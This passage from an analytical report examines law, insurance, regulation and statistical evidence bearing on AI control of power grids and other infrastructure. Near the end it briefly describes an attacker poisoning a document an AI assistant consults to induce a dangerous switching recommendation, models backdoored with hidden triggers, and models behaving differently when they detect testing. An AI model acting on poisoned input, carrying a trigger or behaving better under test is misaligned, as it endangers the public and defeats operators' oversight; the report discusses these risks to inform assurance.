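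An operator's reason to hold AI back would depend largely on what courts count as proper care. If proper care requires a person to approve each switching command, an operator that lets AI control the breakers is negligent, so it has a strong reason to keep a person in that role. If thorough testing before installation is enough, the operator can give AI control and leave the remaining risk to its customers.

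#### The new EU rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies to products that come onto the market or into service after 8 December 2026. It counts software as a product, and manufacturers must compensate people harmed by defective products regardless of fault, as Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues explain in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025).

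The directive makes it easier for claimants to win cases about AI. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that one is likely, the court must presume the defect unless the manufacturer rebuts it. The same applies to the link between the defect and the damage. Manufacturers cannot use a contract to limit their liability to an injured person. They can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence could appeal to developers whose models behave in ways no one foresaw.

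Most of this pressure falls on developers and equipment makers. Buying an AI and connecting it to its breakers does not by itself make a utility liable under the directive, although the utility would count as a manufacturer if it built the AI for its own use. Victims may still be able to sue the utility under other national laws. The directive could also affect the utility's choice, because a developer that expects lawsuits may charge more or refuse to sell for that use.

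The directive also leaves out much of the harm that a blackout causes. Only individuals can claim, mainly for death, injury and damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, so a factory could not claim for a week's lost production. The directive excludes nuclear accidents that international treaties already cover. It also doesn't solve Shavell's problem. If the liable company is insolvent, member states may compensate victims through special schemes, but the directive doesn't require them to. Many governments were making slow progress on the necessary national laws in June 2026, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*.

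### Insurance

Insurance could close the gap between what an accident costs and what an operator can pay. An insurer that had to cover the whole $100 billion disaster would charge at least $100 million a year, and delegation would no longer be worth $20 million to the operator. But the operator has little reason to buy that policy, because 95% of the premium would cover losses it would never bear. In Shavell's analysis, a company that is indifferent to risk buys no insurance if its assets are worth less than the harm it might cause, and one that dislikes risk also buys none if its assets are low enough.

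A legal duty to insure would change the operator's choice if insurers could afford to pay for such a disaster. It could also make the operator less careful. Shavell imagines a utility with $200 million in assets that must carry a $1 billion policy for its nuclear plant. If the insurer cannot tell how well the utility trains its staff, the utility has less reason to train them than it would without insurance. Shavell adds in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) that these requirements can shut out companies that ought to be allowed to operate but have few assets.

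Insurers would have trouble seeing how carefully utilities use AI. Even New York's utility regulators said that the extent of AI in utility operations "remains unclear", Utility Dive reports.

#### The AI exclusions of 2025 and 2026

Some insurers are moving in the opposite direction and excluding AI from their policies. Bloomberg Government's *Policyholders Should Negotiate to Limit AI Exclusions at Renewal* (2025) describes increasingly broad exclusions spreading that year. In January 2026 ISO, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced three exclusions for generative AI. Two remove cover for bodily injury and property damage, the harms a power plant failure would cause.

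The number of policies with these exclusions is unknown. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that more insurers are filing to use them, but some may hesitate for fear of losing customers, or may charge extra for the risk instead. The law firm Jones Day notes in *AEye on Coverage* (2026) that the ISO exclusion is optional. Cyber or property policies may also still cover some AI-related losses.

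The exclusions' wording is also ambiguous. ISO defines generative AI as a trained system that can create "content or responses", according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. That clearly covers a language model that writes switching commands, but it might not cover a small model that calculates a voltage setting. If courts read the definition narrowly, the exclusions will give operators another reason to prefer older, narrower AI to control equipment.

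An insurance exclusion makes an operator more careful about accidents it can afford, because it would have to pay for them itself. It adds much less caution about a $100 billion disaster, because the operator's loss still stops at $5 billion. The exclusions also don't show that insurers have studied AI in control rooms and judged it too dangerous. The broker Gallagher counted a 978% rise in AI lawsuits between 2021 and 2025, according to Insurance Journal, but most of the litigation so far has concerned issues such as copyright, privacy and discrimination.

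### Managers and blame

The managers who decide whether to delegate control to AI can have good reason to refuse even when their company would gain. If AI saves a utility $20 million a year, the head of grid operations might get a bonus. If it blacks out a city, the same manager may be fired and investigated.

Insurers may be adding to that reluctance. In 2025 Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of policy, including those that protect directors and officers against lawsuits. Insurance Journal reports that the exclusion extends to a company's policies and procedures on AI. A director sued by shareholders over an AI failure might then have to rely on the company or on personal savings to pay for the defence. Prison is a stronger threat than a lawsuit, and Shavell suggests criminal penalties where a company has too few assets for the risk of being sued to make it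 careful.

Fear of blame is a poor guide to the danger, though. A manager who accepts a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of disaster will almost certainly have retired before it happens, while small, embarrassing errors would be noticed within months. Blame also depends on what everyone else is doing. The first utility to give AI direct control would stand out if anything went wrong. Once most had done so, a manager who still kept a person in control might have to explain an outage that the AI would have prevented. This barrier could therefore hold for years and then weaken quickly.

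It is uncertain how much fear of blame affects operators today. Senator Martin Heinrich told Politico that part of the challenge for some utilities and their regulators was "more cultural" (Colman). He could have meant fear of blame, but he could just as well have meant habit.

### Who pays for the technology?

Many utilities cannot freely spend money on AI. In much of the United States, a state commission decides which costs a utility may pass on to customers through electricity rates, and shareholders pay for any costs the commission rejects.

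Colman describes several refusals to let utilities recover the cost of technology. In 2018 North Carolina's regulators turned down Duke Energy's request to recover the cost of software and sensors that would reduce power losses, and Hawaii's rejected the cost of software for connecting small local grids. In 2020 Illinois declined to let utilities charge customers for cloud computing. These were not AI projects, but advocates of the new tools say such decisions have discouraged utilities from trying them. PG&E now faces resistance to spending $45 million on a programme that includes AI fire-risk forecasts and infrared cameras. One of its vice presidents says the company will deploy the technology more slowly if necessary.

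In the model, refusing to let a utility recover its costs lowers *B*. Passing the AI's savings on to customers also lowers *B*, because the company keeps less of them. But a commission that let the utility recover accident costs from customers would lower *s*, giving the utility less reason to avoid accidents.

Regulators refuse these costs mainly to keep bills down, not to keep people in control. A commission worried about rising bills might reject a camera that spots wildfires as readily as an AI that operates breakers. Pressure on costs could even favour more delegation, because a utility that has to prove savings might find it easier to justify an AI that replaces a night shift than one that only advises the staff.

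The barrier is also starting to weaken. Maine and Virginia now require regulators to consider alternatives to expensive grid construction, and the US Energy Department is offering $1.9 billion in grants to get more capacity out of transmission systems. Mishal Thadani, whose company Rhizome Data sells AI climate modelling to utilities, told Colman that most of the company's new business comes from utilities responding to stricter regulators. Those regulators want calculations that justify each investment, and AI can help produce them.

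AI developers know that utilities face limits on spending. John McCarrick, OpenAI's head of global energy policy, told Politico that utilities "cannot decide to spend a lot of money on technology" as big banks can. Aaron Mak's report *Sam Altman pitches utilities on AI grid defense* (2026) includes the remark in its account of meetings between OpenAI and the largest American power companies. OpenAI was proposing to help the companies defend their networks against hackers, so the remark is not evidence that cost keeps AI from controlling the grid.

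Cost may soon matter less for that kind of tool. OpenAI will give electricity providers and water systems access to its models through its Daybreak for America programme, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). S&P Global reports that a June 2026 executive order also directed federal agencies to help local utilities obtain AI security tools.

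Security tools can also bring AI closer to controlling equipment. An AI that only looks for vulnerabilities can work with read access, but one that repairs them needs permission to change software. If a utility extended that permission to its operational technology, a faulty repair could stop a plant just as a wrong command could. And if the tool were free, the utility would not have to ask its commission for the money, so the commission would have fewer chances to ask what the AI can change.

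## What do laws and regulators forbid, and what do they only slow?

Hardly any law forbids a power company to let AI control its circuit breakers. Aviation and nuclear regulators have to approve the most safety-critical changes before a company can make them. Electricity and water companies mostly face duties that they can fulfil while an AI is in control, and official advice that they are free to ignore. Unlike a ban, which would apply however good the AI became, an approval requirement stops a company only until it can produce the evidence the regulator wants.

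### Outright bans

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, bans a short list of practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour. Companies that break these bans risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover. None of the bans concerns the control of infrastructure. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended the list to AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. It also postponed the rules on AI in power and water supply.

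Outside the military, the US rules for nuclear reactors come closest to banning AI control. They forbid a plant's owner from letting anyone but a licensed operator use the controls that directly change the reactor's power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission grants those licences to people, so an AI cannot hold one. But the rule has never excluded automation, and protection systems already shut reactors down without waiting for the staff. An owner could argue that an AI is also equipment supervised by licensed staff, and the dispute would then be about whether it is safe. The rule may also change, because a presidential order of May 2025 gave the commission 18 months to rewrite its regulations.

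### Prior approval

#### Nuclear plants

The owner of a US nuclear plant can change it without the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's permission unless the change would, for example, raise the chance of an accident more than minimally or make possible a type of accident that the plant's safety analysis does not cover. Using an AI to schedule maintenance usually wouldn't require permission, but letting one adjust the reactor's cooling probably would. The owner would then have to convince the commission that the model behaves safely in conditions absent from its training.

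The American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators published joint principles on AI in 2024. The principles sort uses of AI by how much harm a failure could do and how much autonomy the AI has, and they discuss what evidence a developer should gather. They do not prohibit any use, so an owner with good enough evidence can still apply for approval.

#### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft designs in Europe. In a March 2024 concept paper, it sorted AI applications into levels by how much authority people give them. The table compares these levels, plus the agency's level 0, with the steps of delegation.

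| EASA level | What the AI does | Step of delegation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | None |
| 1A and 1B | Sharpens what a person perceives, or helps the person choose an action | Advisory use |
| 2A and 2B | Can choose and carry out actions, while a person oversees them and can override any of them | Human approval, or direct control with a person watching |
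| 3A | Has full authority, while a person monitors from a distance | Direct control with a person watching remotely |
| 3B | Has full authority, with no person involved | Direct control without a person watching |

At level 2, either the person or the AI can make the decision, so EASA's scheme does not separate systems that need a person to approve each action from those that don't. In November 2025 the agency proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to Unmanned Airspace, these would prepare the industry for levels 1 and 2, and a second proposal will apply them to particular areas of aviation. If EASA adopts the specifications, companies will have a regular way to get approval for some forms of direct AI control.

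EASA has set a firmer limit based on the consequences of failure. Engineers give each piece of aircraft software an assurance level from A, where a failure could bring down the aircraft, to E, where a failure would not affect safety. In the 2024 paper, EASA said it would initially refuse machine learning in items at levels A and B, and at the strictest levels for air traffic software, because experience was limited and there were not yet accepted ways to meet some of the hardest requirements. For models that learn from unlabelled data, it would accept only level D, where a failure has minor effects.

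This limit applies no matter how closely a pilot watches the AI. It excludes a model that only gives advice if bad advice could bring down the aircraft, but it may allow a model that acts by itself if its failure would only be a nuisance. A rule that merely required human approval would allow the first model and exclude the second.

EASA also intends the limit to be temporary and plans to revisit it after gaining experience with machine learning. Companies cannot gain that experience in the functions the limit rules out, so they would have to argue from less critical ones. In June 2026 EASA (2026) published a proposed new issue of the concept paper that explores level 3, including operations with no human user present, and took comments until 12 August. The proposal does not authorise anyone to fly such a system. Still, EASA has gone from guidance on assistance to guidance on full machine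 authority within a few years, which fits the expansion view better than the idea of a fixed barrier.

Companies don't have to wait for the final rules. In its 2023 roadmap, EASA said it was already applying its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions. These are extra requirements that a regulator writes for one design when the general rules don't cover a new feature.

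Approval is a weaker barrier where the operator and the regulator are the same organisation. The FAA both runs air traffic control and oversees its safety, so it did not need an outside regulator's consent to extend the SMART planning tool nationwide. SMART makes suggestions, so it would probably be at level 1B in the European scheme.

### Duties on developers and operators

#### The EU's high-risk category

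Most of the AI Act's requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which Annex III lists by use. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard counts six such uses in critical infrastructure: AI as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity.

Before selling such a system, the developer must assess its risks, test it, document it and design it for human oversight. An outside body has to certify some other kinds of high-risk AI, but developers of infrastructure AI check their own compliance, so they don't need prior approval. National authorities enforce these requirements and can fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

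Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. A separate article requires the operator to assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. Neither article requires a person to approve each action. The Act does require two people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it, but only when AI identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features.

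Under the Act, an AI could therefore open circuit breakers by itself, provided that a competent person could override and stop it. Breakers act so fast that this person could often prevent only the next mistake. Courts have not decided whether such oversight counts as effective, because the rules do not apply yet.

#### What counts as a safety component

The 2026 regulation also clarified which systems fall into the category. A component performs a safety function if its developer intends it to prevent or reduce risks to property or to people's health and safety. AI intended only to assist users, optimise performance or automate work does not. But any component whose failure would endanger people or property also counts, whatever its developer intended.

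An AI system can have direct control of a power plant without clearly being high-risk under the Act. A system that opens a breaker when a transformer overheats is clearly covered, because it performs a safety function. A system that uses electricity prices to set the plant's output for the next hour is meant to optimise performance, so it is high-risk only if its failure would endanger people or property. Its developer might argue that the local controllers would keep the plant within safe limits, while a critic might argue that a blackout would cut power to hospitals.

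An explanatory passage in the original Act makes the second case even harder. It describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure but are not needed for it to function. Read literally, this could exclude an AI that a plant cannot run without. The passage also excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity, so a tool that fixes vulnerabilities in control-room software might fall outside the category even though a faulty fix could stop the plant.

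The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) give examples to help companies with such cases, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. According to the law firm William Fry, the Commission resisted pressure to read the category broadly.

The Act also treats a utility as the provider, with the developer's duties, if it buys a general-purpose model that the developer did not intend for high-risk work and uses it as a safety component. The utility would then have to document and test a model that another company built and may be unwilling to explain. This could deter a small water company more than the fine.

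#### The postponement to December 2027

The EU has delayed its high-risk AI rules for critical infrastructure by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, the rules will apply from 2 August 2028. The EU said it delayed the rules because technical standards were late, member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities, and compliance was proving more burdensome than expected.

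The exemption for existing systems may matter more than the delay. A developer that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the rules apply can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements. A company that installs a single AI pump controller in November 2027 could sell a thousand more in 2030. It loses the exemption if it significantly changes the design, which gives it a reason not to make such changes even when they would make the controller safer. However, the original Act set a compliance deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

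The exemption would be easier to keep for narrow software that stays the same for years than for a general-purpose model that its developer replaces every few months. In this respect, European law will slow the most capable systems more than older ones.

Factories and pumping stations also depend on machinery, which the 2026 regulation moved out of the AI Act's main rules. The Commission must now add equivalent AI requirements to the separate machinery law, and these must apply by August 2028.

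#### US grid standards

Companies that run North America's high-voltage grid must follow NERC's reliability standards. In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves the standards, and fines for violations can exceed $1 million a day. NERC requires certified people to fill the control-room positions responsible for real-time decisions, so a utility could not leave those positions vacant and let an AI run the grid.

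However, the standards do not require certified operators to approve every action. Control software already sends power plants new output targets every few seconds to balance supply and demand, without anyone approving each one. If a utility replaced that software with an AI, the AI would have direct control while a certified operator remained on duty.

NERC's cybersecurity standards may hold language models back more than its staffing rules do. The standards are largely written for utilities that control the machines that run their critical software, but the most capable models usually run in a developer's data centre. A utility would have trouble showing that such a model complies. NERC has been working on changes to accommodate cloud services, so this obstacle could shrink even if no one decides that AI should control the grid.

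Federal law also excludes local distribution lines, which state regulators oversee, from these standards. Entergy Louisiana reportedly uses automatic rerouting on such lines. The most advanced use of AI in the US grid has appeared where the federal reliability rules do not apply, probably in part because the stakes are lower there.

#### Laws on frontier AI

Recent laws on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, mostly regulate developers. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models also applies to the companies that supply them. Under these rules, a developer may have to study whether its model could help someone attack a power grid, but a grid company doesn't need permission to connect the model to its own equipment.

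Montana is an exception. Its Right to Compute Act of 2025 allows organisations to give AI control of critical infrastructure, but requires those that do to have a risk management policy.

### Standards and advice without legal force

#### Functional safety

Functional safety is the part of a plant's safety that depends on equipment responding correctly, such as a valve that closes when pressure rises too far. The main international standard for it is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. Under it, engineers identify each hazard, decide which safety functions will control it, and give each function a safety integrity level from 1 to 4. Functions at higher levels must be more reliable and be developed with more rigorous methods.

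The standard is not a law, but many customers write it or its sector versions into contracts, and regulators often treat it as good practice. A supplier that ignored it would have trouble selling a shutdown system for a chemical plant. The 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults at levels 2 to 4, but a developer can still do so if it justifies the choice to the assessor.

IEC 61508 relies on engineers specifying what software should do and then checking that it does so. They can't write a complete specification for a model that learned its behaviour from data. A 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, therefore classifies AI by how well existing safety methods can deal with it and by the role it plays. An AI that makes decisions inside a safety function needs the most scrutiny, while one that engineers use only to help design the function needs less. The report offers only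 guidance. ISO and IEC have also been working on a more detailed specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

These standards restrict AI much less in ordinary control than in safety functions. A plant can let an AI adjust fuel and steam to save money if a separate, conventional system shuts the boiler down when pressure gets too high. The safety case then depends mainly on the conventional system. This arrangement works well for a boiler, which is safe once it is off, but less well for a power grid, because a shutdown is the disaster that operators are trying to prevent.

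#### The guidance of December 2025

On 3 December 2025, CISA and cyber agencies from six other countries issued advice to operators on machine learning, language models and AI agents in operational technology. CISA wants operators to understand the risks of AI first, and then to ask whether they need it or whether an established method would do the job.

The guidance illustrates this assessment with a fictional company that wants to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The company sets its goals in advance, including a 25% cut in downtime and a 15% cut in maintenance costs, and requires false alarms to be rare. The worst outcome listed in the example is replacing equipment too early. A useful AI whose errors do little harm is easy to approve, so the example gives little help to an operator assessing an AI that opens breakers.

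CISA warns that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions because they can invent plausible but false information, and because AI in general may not be dependable enough to make critical decisions independently. "Safety" here means functional safety, or protection from physical harm. The warning clearly covers a language model that decides whether to shut down a boiler, but it is less clear whether it covers one that schedules the boiler's output.

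CISA's advice to limit direct control without a human in the loop is also softer than it sounds. CISA and its partner agencies give safety and slow responses as their reasons, but they also advise plants where AI is already updating the control logic to set safety thresholds, compare the AI's output with other sensors, and build in points at which a person steps in. The NSA (2025), one of those agencies, summarises the recommendation in its press release as keeping a human in the loop for critical decisions, which leaves each operator to decide which decisions are critical.

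Much of the rest of the guidance deals with what happens when the AI fails. It says operators should test a system away from live equipment first, then on more realistic setups that include real hardware. They should decide in advance how poorly it must perform before the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. Logs should identify the AI separately from people and other machines, so that investigators can tell which actions it took. CISA also wants staff to keep practising manual skills and to check AI output against other evidence, such as a vibration sensor or their own senses.

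Operators of equipment with built-in AI should negotiate contracts that specify what the AI does, where its model runs and whether they can switch it off. Small utilities rarely have the bargaining power to insist on this.

Nobody enforces this voluntary advice. It could still carry some weight in court, since a judge deciding whether a utility took proper care might ask why it ignored the advice of seven governments. A regulator or insurer could also copy the recommendations into binding terms. Until someone does, an operator can disregard the clearest official statement against letting language models make safety decisions without penalty.

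### Do the rules keep out safer systems?

Supporters of faster adoption complain that regulators, under safety rules, count the accidents an AI might cause and ignore those it would prevent. Suppose a new warning system would prevent ten crashes over its lifetime and cause one. A regulator that examined only the system's failures might reject it, which would result in nine more crashes than approving it.

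EASA (2026) accepts part of this argument. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, it wrote that some AI applications improve safety in ways that conventional methods could not. An unsigned blog post, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), covers the opening chapters of EASA's proposed new concept paper. According to the post, EASA could lower an AI's required assurance level by one step if the AI demonstrably made operations safer overall, but never where a failure would be catastrophic. The post also describes "shadow operations", in which a system gathers real-world data before its developer seeks full approval. That would make it easier to gain experience in functions from which AI is excluded.

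The complaint is plausible for aviation, but it is hard to prove because a system that never flies has no safety record. It is much weaker for electricity. Neither NERC's standards nor the AI Act's high-risk rules would have stopped an American or European utility from giving AI direct control of many functions in 2026, yet AI in regional grid control rooms remained advisory. Legal bans therefore cannot be the main reason AI was limited to that role. Doubts about reliability, fear of blame and the cost of replacing old equipment are better explanations, and all three could diminish without any change in the law.

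### What the gaps let through

The opposite criticism is that rules arrive late and miss the ways AI gains influence. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review from Australia's national science agency, argue that infrastructure companies are adopting generative and agentic AI faster than assurance methods are maturing. They find that existing frameworks offer little guidance on old equipment, systems that can never be switched off for testing, or vendor-controlled models. CISA concedes that current AI standards mostly suit office computing.

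Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical scenario in which every step is ordinary. A grid company gives its staff an AI assistant for sorting incidents, planning maintenance and supporting decisions. An attacker alters a document the assistant consults. During an emergency, the assistant recommends a dangerous switching action that looks consistent with procedure, and a tired operator accepts it.

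Few of the rules would clearly have prevented that action. The assistant's stated purpose is to help users, so its vendor could argue that it is not a safety component under the AI Act. A certified person made the decision, as NERC requires. A human was in the loop, as CISA advises, although the operator should also have followed CISA's advice to check the output against other evidence. Thapa and colleagues also warn of "shadow AI", which staff use without approval or records. For example, an engineer who asks a public chatbot how to restart a pump bypasses every approval process.

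Even a legal requirement for human oversight might not keep a person involved. The blog post reports that, for the highest level of automation, EASA's proposal includes "delegated oversight", in which an independent system imitates a watchful human. EASA intends this to satisfy Article 14, according to the post. If regulators accepted that reading, a company could meet the requirement with a second piece of software. That software could well react faster and miss less than a tired controller, but the law would no longer guarantee that a person could notice a mistake in time to stop it.

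## How much evidence would show that an AI is safe enough to be in control?

Even where no rule forbids delegation, an operator has to persuade its board that its AI is safe before the board approves the project, its insurer before it sets a premium, and a court after an accident. Engineers use "assurance" to mean the evidence and argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Assurance is fairly easy to get when failures are common and do little harm, because a trial soon shows how often they happen. When failures are disastrous and very rare, a trial long enough to measure their rate would take longer than anyone can wait.

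### The rule of three

Suppose an AI has run a system for *n* hours without a failure, and that failures happen at a constant average rate of *r* per hour. The chance of getting through *n* hours without one is e^(−*rn*). If *r* is high, such a clean record would take a lot of luck. Statisticians usually rule out any rate that would give the record a chance of less than 5%. The highest rate they can't rule out satisfies

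e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *r* = −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*.

By the rule of three, an operator needs about 3/*r* hours without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *r* per hour. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the true rate could still be 3 per 1,000 hours.

Aviation regulators want no more than about one catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems in a billion flight hours. Testing to show this would take 3 billion hours without a failure. One unit would need about 342,000 years, and 10,000 units running day and night would need 34 years. A single failure would make the test much longer.

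The power company in the earlier model has a similar problem. If its AI could cause a $100 billion disaster, society would want the yearly probability of one to be below 1 in 5,000. Showing this from experience would take 15,000 plant-years without a disaster, or 15 years at 1,000 plants. The AI may well be that safe from the first day, but nobody could tell from its record until then.

### Why more testing doesn't solve the problem

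In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) examine possible ways around this problem. They use a target ten times stricter, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Software that just met it would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing. A single failure would take more than a million years to appear with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

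Testers could fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement, but this can still take far too long because each remaining bug is harder to find than the last. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, one program failed on 98% of inputs after its first fix and on less than 0.1% after its sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to show up.

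Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and have the versions vote on each output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, at least two of the three will fail on the same run about three times in a trillion. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Without independence, engineers have to measure how often versions fail together, which takes as long as the original test. The same doubt would apply to three language models voting on a switching command, since they have probably learned from much of the same text.

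Butler and Finelli found one exception, for systems that make few decisions. Flight control software responds to ten or more inputs a second, so it has a huge number of chances to fail even on a short flight. A system that made one decision a day could be shown to meet their target with about 400 million simulated days. If each day took a tenth of a second to simulate, one computer would need 16 months. An AI that draws up the next day's schedule for a region's power stations would be such a system. However, the simulated days must resemble real ones, and testers must be able to tell whether each answer is right. A program can check a schedule against the physics of the grid, but it can't check whether an AI handled an unfamiliar emergency sensibly.

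Regulators already approve critical aircraft software without 3 billion hours of testing, because they also accept checks of the code against its specification. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 recognises that testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability. Without a complete specification to check a trained model against, its developer has to rely more on testing, which is weaker evidence about rare failures.

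### What driverless cars have shown

Driverless cars offer the best public test of how well a record of safe operation can show that a system is safe. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how many miles the cars would have to drive to provide that evidence. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of continuous driving. Measuring a similar death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before launch.

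The table compares that figure with other targets. The times for cars assume 4 million miles a week, roughly the pace of the American robotaxi company Waymo in 2026.

| Claim to be shown | Record needed without a failure | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| No more injuries than human drivers, at 77 reported per 100 million miles | 3.9 million miles | About a week |
| No more deaths than human drivers | 275 million miles | About 16 months |
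| Less than a 1-in-5,000 yearly chance of a power plant disaster | 15,000 plant-years | 15 years at 1,000 plants |
| Less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours | 3 billion hours | 34 years on 10,000 units |

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. They were in about 3 crashes that caused serious injury or death, while average human drivers would have been in about 58 over the same distance in the same areas. For crashes with any reported injury, the figures were about 180 and 1,020. The gap is much too large to be chance. The company did the analysis itself, but it must report its crashes to the federal government, and it has published its methods in peer-reviewed journals.

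The comparison is with the average for all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. Control room staff at a power station are trained and presumably sober, so they would be harder for an AI to outperform.

#### The few deaths

Waymo says its cars have not yet driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison of deaths. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes three fatal crashes involving its cars, none of which appears to have been Waymo's fault. In Dallas, for example, an SUV hit a man and knocked him into the lane of a Waymo, which also hit him, according to the police account in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car*.

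The figure for human drivers also includes deaths that a given driver did not cause, so a fair comparison has to count all three deaths in Waymo's crashes. If the fleet kept up its pace, it had driven about 320 million miles by early October, so its rate was about one death per 100 million miles, close to the 2013 national average of 1.09. But with three deaths, the 3 in the rule of three becomes about 7.8, so the true rate could be as high as 2.4 per 100 million miles. To show that its rate is no higher than 1.09, Waymo would need to drive about 710 million miles in total without a fourth death.

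Even that comparison is a little unfair to Waymo, because the national figure spreads a death in a two-car crash over the miles driven by both cars, while Waymo's figure counts the same death against Waymo's miles alone. The injury data make it likely that Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do, but the death data alone cannot show it.

Waymo also gathered most of this evidence while carrying passengers. A city can accept this risk when crashes are minor and frequent, because it can stop the service after a few bad weeks. A grid operator cannot learn about regional blackouts this way, because they are rare and even one can do serious harm.

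#### Freeways

Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets. The company has driven too few freeway miles to compare them, but it still offered freeway rides in several cities. In November 2026 California ordered Waymo's driverless cars off the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard", according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). The state said the cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones, the Bulgarian newspaper СЕГА reported in *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026). Three did so on 5 November, and the next day another tried to get round police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic.

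Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere and recalled its fleet of 4,488 vehicles. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) reports that the recall notice lists eleven closed-lane incidents in about six weeks, none of which caused a collision or injury. More than a quarter of a billion miles of good driving on city streets had provided little evidence of how the cars would behave around a closed freeway lane.

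### Why general-purpose models are harder to assess

The rule of three depends on the system and its use staying the same. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes the software reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini making this point about driverless cars in a mailing-list discussion. Waymo's figures don't strictly meet this assumption because they pool miles from many software releases. The company argues that dividing the miles by release would leave too few to analyse, and that most of the miles come from recent releases.

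A developer may replace a general-purpose model every few months, and the new one may behave differently in ways that neither the developer nor the operator intended. Strictly, *n* then resets to zero. An operator can count the old hours only if it has another reason to think the update did not affect safety. A utility that installs every update might never collect even a full year of evidence on the model it is using.

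A safety record can also become outdated when conditions change, even if the model stays the same. An AI may have earned a perfect record on a power grid before large data centres changed the pattern of demand. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that infrastructure crises often go beyond anything in an AI's training data. In such a crisis the AI may do nothing, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically.

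Some situations are so rare that a trial will probably miss them. If a plant meets a certain combination of faults once every ten years, a one-year trial has about a 10% chance of including it. Waymo's second recall that month concerned a crash in a rare situation, according to AutoSpies. A police officer had signalled one of its cars to stop at an intersection. The car stopped, but when passing traffic hid the officer, it drove on and hit another vehicle.

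People who assist an AI also affect how safe it is. The US National Transportation Safety Board is investigating a January 2026 case in which a Waymo in Austin drove past a stopped school bus with its stop arms extended. A remote worker in Michigan had answered "No" to a prompt from the car. Testing the driving software alone would not have measured the chance of that mistake.

The calculation does not hold for deliberate attacks, because an attacker does not choose inputs at random. If a model fails on one input in a trillion, that input may never come up by chance, but an attacker who finds it can send it immediately. Sharma and Pursiainen also describe models tampered with to work normally until a hidden trigger appears. Ordinary testing would almost certainly miss the trigger, however long it went on. If many utilities used the same model, an attacker who found one such input or trigger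 could use it against them all, so their combined hours of safe operation would be less reassuring than they appear.

A capable model may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report* says it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Volkswagen misled regulators with diesel cars whose software recognised the conditions of an emissions test and ran the engine more cleanly than on the road. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that behaviour deliberately, but a language model might acquire it in training without anyone's knowledge. If it did, a million hours of testing would show only how the model behaves in tests.

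Operators can reduce this problem by giving a model live data without connecting its commands to the plant, then comparing those commands with what the staff do. But the model might detect that its commands have no effect. This method also cannot show what would have happened if the commands had been carried out.

### A simple monitor around a complex AI

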